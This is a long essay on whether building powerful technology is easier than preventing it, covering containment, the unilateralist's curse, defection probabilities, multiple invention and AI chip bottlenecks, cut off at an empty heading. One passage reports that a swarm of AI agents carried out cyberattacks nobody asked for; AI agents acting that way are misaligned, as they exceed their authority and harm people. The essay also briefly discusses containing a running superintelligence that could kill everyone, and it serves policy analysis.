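# Is it easier to create a powerful technology than to prevent anyone from creating it, and what does the answer mean for governing AI?

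## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim is that it is easier to create a powerful technology than to prevent anyone from creating it. Only one group has to succeed once for the technology to exist, so prevention requires every group that could build it, in every country, to fail or hold back for as long as the technology would matter. Governments have tried to restrict or ban margarine, strong encryption, human cloning and nuclear weapons, and their mixed record has encouraged this argument. In debates about AI, people use it to cast doubt on laws and treaties that would stop the development of dangerous systems, and some go further and conclude that nobody should try to stop it.

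A made-up case shows why the claim sounds obvious. Fifty laboratories know how to edit the genes of a human embryo, and nearly everyone in the field agrees that no such embryo should become a child. Forty-nine laboratories comply, but one produces a gene-edited child anyway. Something close to this happened in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg cites He's work, which went ahead without state oversight, to illustrate the idea that whatever people can do, somebody eventually does.

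However, He Jiankui's experiment showed only that a norm failed to stop a first case. It doesn't settle whether other clinics would follow him, whether anyone would come to harm, or whether some other scientist would have done it years earlier without the norm.

### Four claims in one sentence

The claim that creating a powerful technology is easier than preventing it might mean that nobody can stop the first creation, that nobody can stop the technology from spreading to others (proliferation), that nobody can stop people from doing harm with it, or that prevention can only delay these outcomes. The differences matter in practice because a government that has given up on stopping the first creation may still guard the designs, and if it can't guard them, it may still punish misuse.

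To test whether anyone can prevent the first creation of a technology, we would want cases where capable people knew how to build it and wanted to, but never did because of a ban or a shared decision to refrain. Such cases may be rare. They are also hard to identify, because a technology that nobody built leaves little record, and something other than a ban may explain its absence. For example, a 1977 treaty prohibits the military use of weather modification, and no state has a militarily useful version today, but Sandberg notes that the technology was limited and unreliable to begin with. He attributes the apparent success of bans on human reproductive cloning to very low demand. Neither case shows how well a ban would hold for a technology that works and that many people want.

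Spread is easier to study, since one can count who has the technology. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption, and Sandberg reports that the portability of algorithms and code, along with the growth of trade over the internet, largely defeated the export controls. This is good evidence of how hard it is to hold back something people can copy, but it is no evidence of whether anyone could have prevented the invention of strong encryption, because nobody was trying to.

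Harmful use should be measured by how often it happens rather than whether it ever happens. States, and in a few cases individuals, have acquired and used chemical weapons despite the treaties against them, so prevention has failed in the strict sense. Yet Sandberg judges that chemical weapons could be far more widespread than they are. Whether the strict failure or the limited spread matters more depends on how much damage a single use can do.

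The claim about delay is the most precisely stated. Sandberg takes it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it the technology completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture sets no date, so no finite delay can count against it. For example, Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, and nobody built most of a Babbage machine until 1991, although Sandberg says workshops of Babbage's day could probably have managed it. That delay of well over a century is consistent with the conjecture.

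For policymakers, the length of the delay is most of what matters. Estimating it means guessing when the technology would have appeared if nobody had interfered, which is harder than counting holders or listing incidents. A delay can save lives by changing the order in which technologies arrive, even if all of them arrive eventually. Sandberg points out that inventors had no strong reason to develop vaccines after long-range sea voyages rather than before them, and that the opposite order would have spared the New World massive pandemics.

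### Suleyman's containment problem

The bestselling book *The Coming Wave* (2023) shows how easily the four claims can be confused. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, wrote it with Bhaskar. They describe a "containment problem", which is that technologies tend to spread widely, in waves, with effects that nobody can predict or control. Their glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A published excerpt, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution* (2023), applies the term to any stage of development or deployment and adds that in some circumstances it means stopping a technology from proliferating at all. The word therefore covers monitoring a technology, regulating it, preventing its spread and shutting it down.

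Their verdict on it is bleak at first. The opening chapter bears the title "Containment Is Not Possible", and in it the authors write that "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the coming wave of AI and synthetic biology appears to be out of reach. History is their main support. According to SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide to the book, they count nuclear weapons as the only success and even that as partial. Among the failures they list Elizabeth I's attempt to hold back knitting machines and an Ottoman ban on the printing press. (The Ottoman case is shaky. Sandberg finds scant evidence for a comprehensive ban and suspects a story that Europeans told to explain the empire's supposed backwardness.)

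In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) treats it as nearly a law that every foundational technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, and spreads. Europe had one printing press in the 1440s, and fifty years later it had around 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile, and a little over a century later there were more than two billion internal combustion engines.

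These numbers are impressive evidence that technologies spread, but they are almost no evidence about whether people can prevent a technology from being created. Nobody with much power was trying to stop Benz, so his success can't show how well such attempts work. And Suleyman's list of technologies "ever invented" necessarily omits any that people decided not to invent.

But the book's penultimate chapter is called "Containment Must Be Possible", and the last one sets out ten steps toward it. According to P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, these include technical safety research, audits, choke points that buy time, better corporate governance, treaties and popular movements. Most of these are regulation in a broad sense. When the book came out, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that Suleyman, its author, was campaigning for governments to license powerful AI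 systems. In January 2024 he wrote that containment seeks "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled".

In *The Coming Wave book review*, Gregory objects that the book changes the meaning of "containment" without acknowledging it. At the start, in Gregory's reading, containment means completely removing a technology, and it never works. By the end it means something much closer to regulation, and the reader is supposed to hope that this time it will work. But containment in the regulatory sense has often worked. Gregory's examples are guns, cars, chemical weapons, electrical installations, and even swords and crossbows, which all remain dangerous but cause far fewer calamities than they would without rules.

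Gregory slightly overstates the first half of this. Suleyman and Bhaskar deny in the opening chapter that anyone can control, curb or stop the wave, so their initial claim was not only about removal. That hardly helps them, because their denial then covers the kind of control that cars and wiring have been under for decades. A defender could answer that more dangerous technologies need stricter standards, since a society can tolerate rules that allow a steady number of road deaths but not rules that allow one engineered pandemic. This seems right to me about AI and biology, but it concerns how much failure a society can survive and doesn't show that past regulation has failed.

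Other reviewers of Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* have understood containment in different ways. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), writing in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, take it to mean regulation, technical safety, new forms of ownership and accountability. Their main complaint is that Suleyman relies on nation-states for a job that has to be international. Captain Brad Worley, reviewing the book for Air University, thinks Suleyman undermines his own call to action by showing that past containment largely failed, and finds most of the book's ten steps unattainable. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI developments. Their doubt is about prevention at the source, and a licensing scheme could be quite useful without resolving it.

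Suleyman's company has since used the word in another way. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* warns that people would have to contain a self-improving system of this kind "in perpetuity", with every laboratory, start-up and government constantly alert. As before, everyone must succeed, because a single failure is enough to defeat containment. But here they would be containing a running AI system, after failing to prevent its creation.

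### How a frontier AI model comes to exist

The gap in difficulty between creating a technology and copying it is unusually wide for AI. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, need a great many specialised chips and data centres with enough electricity to run them. They also need data (text, computer code, images, worked solutions to problems), methods for turning the data into a capable model, and skilled people who can keep a very large computation from going wrong.

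These come together in a training run. The model starts as a huge collection of more or less random numbers. Software feeds it fragments of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months, in a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where software or people can score the result. The total amount of calculation is the model's compute. Suleyman's 2024 essay puts the growth in compute for large models at a billionfold over a decade.

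Training produces a set of numbers called the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model without the training data, the training cluster or the people who designed the run.

*The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one only requires moving a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and crosses a ten-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in early 2023. Later that year, Bremmer and Suleyman, writing for the International Monetary Fund, put the marginal cost of an AI model at zero. That is roughly true of copying a model but misleading about using it, since the strongest models still need expensive hardware to run.

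A rule that works on creation may do nothing about spread. Governments can intervene before a model exists because data centres are large and their owners must buy chips from somebody. Once someone steals the model's weights, or the developer publishes them for anyone to download (an open-weight model), nobody can reliably recall the copies. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that open-sourcing future models would put destabilising tools in everybody's hands. That claim is about spread, and it could be correct even if nobody can stop such models from being created in the first place.

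The claim also depends on what would be prevented. AI already exists, and so, by definition, does frontier AI. Preventing creation therefore makes sense only for a level of ability that no model has reached, such as superintelligence or the narrower ability to find a certain class of software flaw. A narrow, fixed capability may become cheap to reproduce while the frontier stays expensive, so evidence about one can be misleading about the other.

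### Why the question is urgent in late 2026

Frontier AI developers are now asking for slower progress themselves. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models' capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. In November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

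None of this is a call for prevention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that developers slow down but still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His company makes its money by building the technology, so his judgement that nobody could stop it deserves some suspicion. But his position is coherent, because he argued in the September essay that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The delay he disclosed in November was at least six weeks, and in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

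## Why would creating be easier than preventing?

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks held back one company. Its rivals could carry on as before, so the delay by itself could not keep anyone else from building a more capable model. People who think creation is easier than prevention regard this as the normal situation. Their argument has five premises:

1. One success, by anybody anywhere, is enough.
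2. Prevention has to cover every actor capable of building the technology, including any that nobody has noticed.
3. Prevention has to last for as long as the technology would matter, while a builder can fail for decades and still succeed in the end.
4. Knowledge is hard to withdraw once it is public, so each new builder starts closer to the goal than the last one did.
5. The builder keeps much of the gain from building, while everyone shares the benefit of restraint, including those who show none.

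The first three claims follow almost directly from what prevention means. They show that prevention can fail in more ways than creation can, but not that any of those failures is likely. Showing that a failure is likely requires the claims about knowledge and private gain, which could be false for a particular technology.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, based his argument mostly on private gain. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that people would keep working towards machines of greater than human intelligence even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation, he thought, brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is persuasive about a law in one country but much weaker when all governments are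 afraid, because a government that expects a machine to destroy it has little military reason to build one.

In a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of AI, classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A small group with enough money and skill can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, and a unanimous strategy fails if a single party refuses. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult, and giving one up altogether tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible.

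Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, applied similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He argued that a leading developer can't prevent AGI by deciding not to build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five other actors would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker ones. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He also argued that it wouldn't help for a careful developer to build a deliberately weak, safe system, because a careless rival could build a stronger one six months later.

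Yudkowsky didn't explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors, and whether rivals usually follow that closely is a separate historical question. His main point holds even if the numbers are wrong. As long as more actors keep becoming capable, an agreement among today's leaders won't bind the ones who come later.

### When everyone means well

Builders may not need a selfish motive. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but thought secrecy was doing more harm by keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this as one example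 of the unilateralist's curse, which is that when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group.

Suppose that five laboratories could each publish the same discovery, and that publishing it would do harm, though none of them knows this. Each laboratory estimates the value of publishing and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too low as too high, so the laboratories have no bias on average. But one positive estimate is enough for the discovery to be published, so the most optimistic laboratory decides the outcome. The more laboratories there are, the further the highest estimate tends to lie above the true value.

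If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1-(1-p)^N. In the paper's main example, the step's true value is -1 and the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

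The agents in this model are naive, since they don't consider what they could learn from the others' inaction. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyses what happens if they do. A scientist who favours publishing a paper can reason that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others presumably thought it a bad idea. Suppose there are five scientists, each judges correctly 75% of the time, and the other four would all publish if they thought it worthwhile. If she learns that all four held back, she should lower her confidence that publication is good from 75% to about 4%.

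But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and silence no longer carries information. In the stable outcome, each scientist who favours publication goes ahead only sometimes, about 15% of the time if there are fifteen scientists of the same accuracy. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of appearing, compared with 99% if everyone follows their first impression. A majority vote would cut that chance to less than 2%. So a group can nearly remove the curse if its members know who the others are, can vote, and respect the result, all of which will be difficult for competing laboratories that keep their work secret.

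Some people think the curse does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among people who did good by defying those around them, and argues that strong pressures to conform already hold most people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They think it is unclear whether conformity would have made history go better, and that the curse may have offset too much deference.

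The post's more relevant objection is that well-meaning people who act alone are at most a minor factor in spreading weapons technology. That seems right for most weapons, which states build for their own advantage, but superintelligence could be different. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rests on the view that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody, including the builder. If that is true, the builder gains nothing, and the people most likely to build it are those who most underestimate the danger. The curse would then describe even selfish builders quite well.

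### How the risk adds up

Extending the same formula over time gives a rough measure of how hard prevention is. Suppose N actors could build a technology, and each has a chance p, in any year, of building it despite an agreement or order not to. If their choices are independent, one actor holds back for one year with probability 1-p. All N hold back for T years with probability (1-p)^(NT), so the chance that at least one builds it in that time is 1-(1-p)^(NT).

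| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Years | Chance that someone breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% | 10 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 100 | 78% |

These percentages only illustrate the formula. An actor with a 5% chance of creating the technology each year looks fairly trustworthy, since on average it would wait 20 years. But with three such actors, the expected wait until one of them creates it is only about 7 years, and with twenty it is about a year and a half.

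With three actors, cutting each one's yearly chance of creating the technology from 5% to 0.5% lengthens the average wait until one succeeds from about 7 years to about 67. The restriction therefore succeeds if its purpose was to gain time to prepare, since it adds about 60 years. It would probably still fail to prevent the technology permanently, because the chance that at least one actor creates it within a century is 78%.

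With a fixed number of actors and a constant p above zero, the chance of a breach approaches 100% over time. This is the mathematical basis for the view that prevention can only delay a technology. But p might fall as inspectors gain experience or as a taboo takes hold. If three actors each start at 5% and p halves every year, the chance that any of them ever breaks ranks is only about 26%. Permanent prevention is therefore possible in this simple model, but only if the temptation or the opportunity keeps shrinking.

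Growth in the number of actors has the opposite effect, raising the chance of a breach. If three actors each have a 0.5% chance of causing a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach within ten years is 14%. If three more actors become capable every year, that chance rises to 56%.

### Where the model goes wrong

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because actors watch each other. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit this with starting the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. One defection, or even a suspected one, can trigger others, so p can rise sharply for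 everyone at once when trust breaks down.

But dependence can also help prevention. Suppose that three actors hold back because they all fear the same inspectors. In 95% of years the inspections work and nobody cheats, and in the other 5% they fail and everybody does. Each actor still has a 5% chance of cheating in any given year, but the chance that anyone cheats within ten years is 40%, compared with 79% if the actors were independent. With twenty actors it is still 40%, whereas at least one of twenty independent actors would almost certainly cheat. Under a common inspection system, the number of actors matters much less than the quality of the inspections, but a failure leads every actor to cheat at once.

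The value of p also depends on what an actor stands to lose, not just on how tempting the technology is. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* considers what would have happened if the drug company Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by deliberately infecting volunteers with covid to test its vaccine. The author expects that the company would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Faster testing was clearly valuable, but Pfizer would probably have lost more than it gained by breaking ranks. The threat of such losses should work well on companies that need licences, customers and respectable staff. It should work less well on a government's military programme, which can keep its work secret and doesn't answer to a drug regulator.

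How many actors can build a technology depends heavily on its cost. The physicist Michael Nielsen expects the first superintelligence to be extremely expensive to make, but thinks cheaper ones will probably follow (Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*). If he is right, few actors will need watching at first, and how long that lasts will depend on how quickly the cost of building frontier AI falls.

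The formula also counts every actor who breaks ranks as successful, though many attempts fail. If only a quarter of those who break ranks ever produce a working version, the ten-year chance of creation with three actors and a p of 5% drops from 79% to about 31%.

A large project needs money, equipment, materials, expertise and sometimes thousands of cooperative people, and the lack of any one of these may stop it. Suppose a secret project employs 1,000 people and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of informing the authorities. If they act independently, the chance that at least one informs within a year is 63%. This is the same formula as before, but now the builder needs everyone to stay loyal, and the people trying to prevent the project need only one informant. Deliberate sabotage also exploits the fact that a single failure can stop a project.

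Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this reversed form of the curse with a story from Norse mythology. The goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. The same problem applies to treaties. If every signatory must ratify an agreement, any one of them can block it. So one country may be able to stop a ban from coming into force, and if the ban does come into force, one country may still be able to break it.

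Prevention becomes much easier if every project needs the same scarce input. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of one bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". According to Nielsen, Taylor's remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, is still so hard to get.

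The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain several kinds of weapon. It bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium, but it never got a nuclear weapon. It did make sarin, a nerve gas, and one historian whom Nielsen quotes estimates that police found enough to kill more than four million people. The cult's motives were the same in both cases, but nuclear materials are harder to obtain and process, which probably explains much of the difference.

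Yudkowsky's side of the debate now relies on a scarce input too. *Can a technology really be stopped?* compares AI with nuclear fission, where private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight. Few people own dozens of the most advanced GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, or run huge data centres, so a ban on developing more capable AI could leave most people unaffected. This argument is compatible with *AGI Ruin*, which treated the abundance of GPUs as a reason why restraint would fail. That earlier essay was about leading developers choosing to hold back, and it made an exception for a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress. The later argument is that governments could impose something close to such a halt.

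Chips are a less secure bottleneck than fissile material in one important respect. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, but even the best bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. Governments that control chips would therefore have to keep tightening the limits or find a way to slow algorithmic progress as well.

### When the asymmetry holds

How much easier it is to create a technology than to prevent it depends on the following conditions.

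- The asymmetry is strong when many actors can build the technology cheaply and in secret, from public knowledge and ordinary materials, and expect to gain from it. Bostrom's imaginary extreme is "easy nukes". In the definition quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, this is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. An everyday example, for harmful use rather than creation, is fire, which anybody can start for free. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire in 2014 and still lost $55 billion.
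- The asymmetry is weak when only a few actors can afford to build, their projects are large enough for others to notice, and the penalties outweigh the expected gains. Prevention may then last for decades, although it becomes harder if the technology gets cheaper or a new government cares less about the penalties.
- The asymmetry is reversed when every project depends on an input that a few suppliers control and that builders can't replace, or on so many people that a single informer can expose it in time for somebody to stop it. It helps if the potential builders don't want the technology very much, or expect it to harm them too. In these conditions the builder needs everything to go right.

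A technology can move from one of these groups to another. Training a frontier AI model is now more like enriching uranium than starting a fire, but better algorithms and published weights make it easier for others to get the same capability.

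## If one developer holds back, will another build it anyway?

If a developer that could train a more capable AI model decides not to, a rival may train it instead. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that the same is true of technology in general. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, by banning one technology or promoting another, but the water still reaches the valley floor. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now, and that these will include AI that can do every human job.

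The three of them run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. The company benefits if engineers believe the work will happen with or without them, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

### The case for inevitability

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876 with designs for almost identical telephones. If Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would probably have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the chip maker Nvidia's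 revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first existed in about 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that scientific discoveries are normally made independently more than once, and that the exceptions are what need explaining. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961. He also observed that scholars had been independently noticing the pattern since at least the early nineteenth century.

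Barnett and colleagues also draw historical evidence from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues explain these similarities by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so people who face the same problem end up solving it the same way.

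People have given up some technologies, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this is easy when something else does the job about as well for about as little money. The United States could do without most nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of abstaining is weak evidence against their view. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, though people may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

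Bostrom's technology completion conjecture sounds similar but is a much weaker claim. In the wording Sandberg quotes, it applies only if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", so a lasting worldwide halt to development wouldn't refute it.

The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. Sandberg points out that nobody could build every possible machine, since their number grows exponentially with the number of parts and resources are finite. A world that got all its electricity from sunlight would have the capability without ever having built a coal plant. So one can accept Bostrom's conjecture and still reject Mechanize's claim about the order in which technologies arrive.

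### What simultaneous discovery shows

We can't use a list like Merton's to work out how common multiple discovery is, because nobody compiles the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy estimates from the second figure that the chance over a whole project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patent applications.

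Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it. After 20 years, there is still a 54% to 67% chance that nobody has, so most discoveries have nobody who would reliably make them if the first scientist did not.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered. The most popular cluster of proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If a more promising idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the central ideas in human knowledge are fairly secure, but that minor ones depend on who happens to be working on them. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

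Several very rich companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and by Amodei's account the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. Barnett and colleagues therefore have a strong case if the question is whether one company could prevent superintelligence by withdrawing. It almost certainly couldn't, and it might delay superintelligence only briefly.

But this evidence concerns what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on. Nobody had forbidden Héroult to smelt aluminium. If governments had closed his workshop, Hall's and everyone else's, we could infer very little about how long the ban would have lasted from the fact that two men had the same idea. Simultaneous discovery is strong evidence that one developer's restraint won't stop a technology, but it tells us little about whether a rule binding all developers would.

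Near-simultaneous invention may also come partly from the rules inventors work under. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, finds that independent teams have produced almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time, which supports the case for inevitability. But he suggests that patents may speed up invention by making people afraid that a competitor will get a dominant patent first, though he finds the historical support for this far from uniform. If he is right, teams finish close together partly because they are racing, and a society can have more or fewer such races.

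Science also diverges when scientists lose touch. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut off most communication between scientists on opposite sides. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two groups' subjects grew less alike in each year of the war. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and everyone he asked in America was stuck too. It turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

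### Ten thousand years and twenty years

The comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish has a similar weakness, because societies can converge over such a long period and still have enormous delays between them. When the two met, the Spanish had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of them. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Mesoamerica was. A delay of only twenty years would be too short to see in the archaeological record, but it might give people enough time to learn to control superintelligence before somebody builds it.

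Drago's *Technocalvinism* responds to the Mechanize essay. (He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that acts on behalf of individual people, so he also has a commercial interest.) He agrees that inventions depend on earlier inventions and that many people may spot the next step at the same time, but he denies that every invention appears soon after it becomes possible. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull them.

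He also mentions a mechanical computer the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

These cases count against the view that technologies appear almost as soon as they can, but they are limited as evidence about prevention. Mesoamericans did invent the wheel but didn't use it widely, and as far as anyone knows, no Roman gave up concrete because they thought it was harmful. The examples show that useful things can go unused or forgotten for a very long time, but not whether people can make that happen on purpose.

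The order of inventions seems easier to change. Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. They might then have had settlements beyond Earth by the time they could fight a nuclear war. He also notes that some inventions, such as long-distance semaphore, go undeveloped for a long time until somebody invests in them.

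Even a determinist can think it matters how an inevitable outcome comes about. Keller, who accepts that label, grants in *Water Above the Ocean* that Britain was always going to lose its empire. But the United States became independent quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, and in India independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Saying only that all four countries became independent leaves out most of what anyone would care about.

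Drago argues that a few avoidable choices brought general AI decades closer. Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most people there didn't expect it to succeed.

"Decades" probably overstates the delay. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that AI breakthroughs tend to come within a fairly narrow window of time. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before they had enough compute to benefit from them. But once compute becomes very cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, and somebody will probably find what is missing. On this view, a different decision at Google might have delayed the field by a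 few years.

That means compute determines when AI arrives, and Barnett and colleagues' own example suggests the same. If GPT-4 came two years after the necessary compute became available, then an earlier or later supply of chips would presumably have meant an earlier or later GPT-4. Governments can tax, license or subsidise the factories that make chips. So the example is better evidence that AI follows compute than that nobody can influence when it arrives.

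### Competition as the engine

Dafoe has also proposed a mechanism that would make technology look autonomous, and it supports the inevitability argument better than any list of inventors. Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with its own direction. Later sociologists and historians objected that a close look shows only people with competing ideas, making decisions and running into dead ends. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right, at different scales.

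Suppose ten states can each adopt a new weapon or a more productive way of farming. Some refuse, perhaps for good reasons. The states that adopt it become richer or win wars, and the others copy them, submit to them or disappear. After a few generations almost every surviving state has the technology, even though each government made its own decision and some would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism. Unlike simultaneous discovery, it explains why restraint might fail even where nearly everybody wants it.

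The pressure to build a technology depends on how intense the competition is. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders push for faster adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other countries, and that the structure of the international system affects how much they have to fear. Keller gives the example of the Amish, who have rejected much of modern technology and still exist. He thinks less efficient societies would have been conquered in a feudal age. The Amish can be less efficient today because nobody is trying to conquer them. Leading AI developers and their governments face stronger competition than the Amish do.

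Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that Barnett and colleagues leave out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. He concedes that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but he thinks the trend is towards more deliberate choice, and that a civilisation capable of acting deliberately could choose among possible technologies. In practice, he expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

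Kulveit is right that past failures to coordinate don't prove that coordination is impossible, but it may come too late. A civilisation that can steer technology in general might take a century or more to emerge, while AI developers may need only a few years to build powerful AI. However, holding back frontier AI requires less coordination than steering all technology. If a handful of governments control the supply of advanced chips, only those governments need to agree.

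### Substitutes

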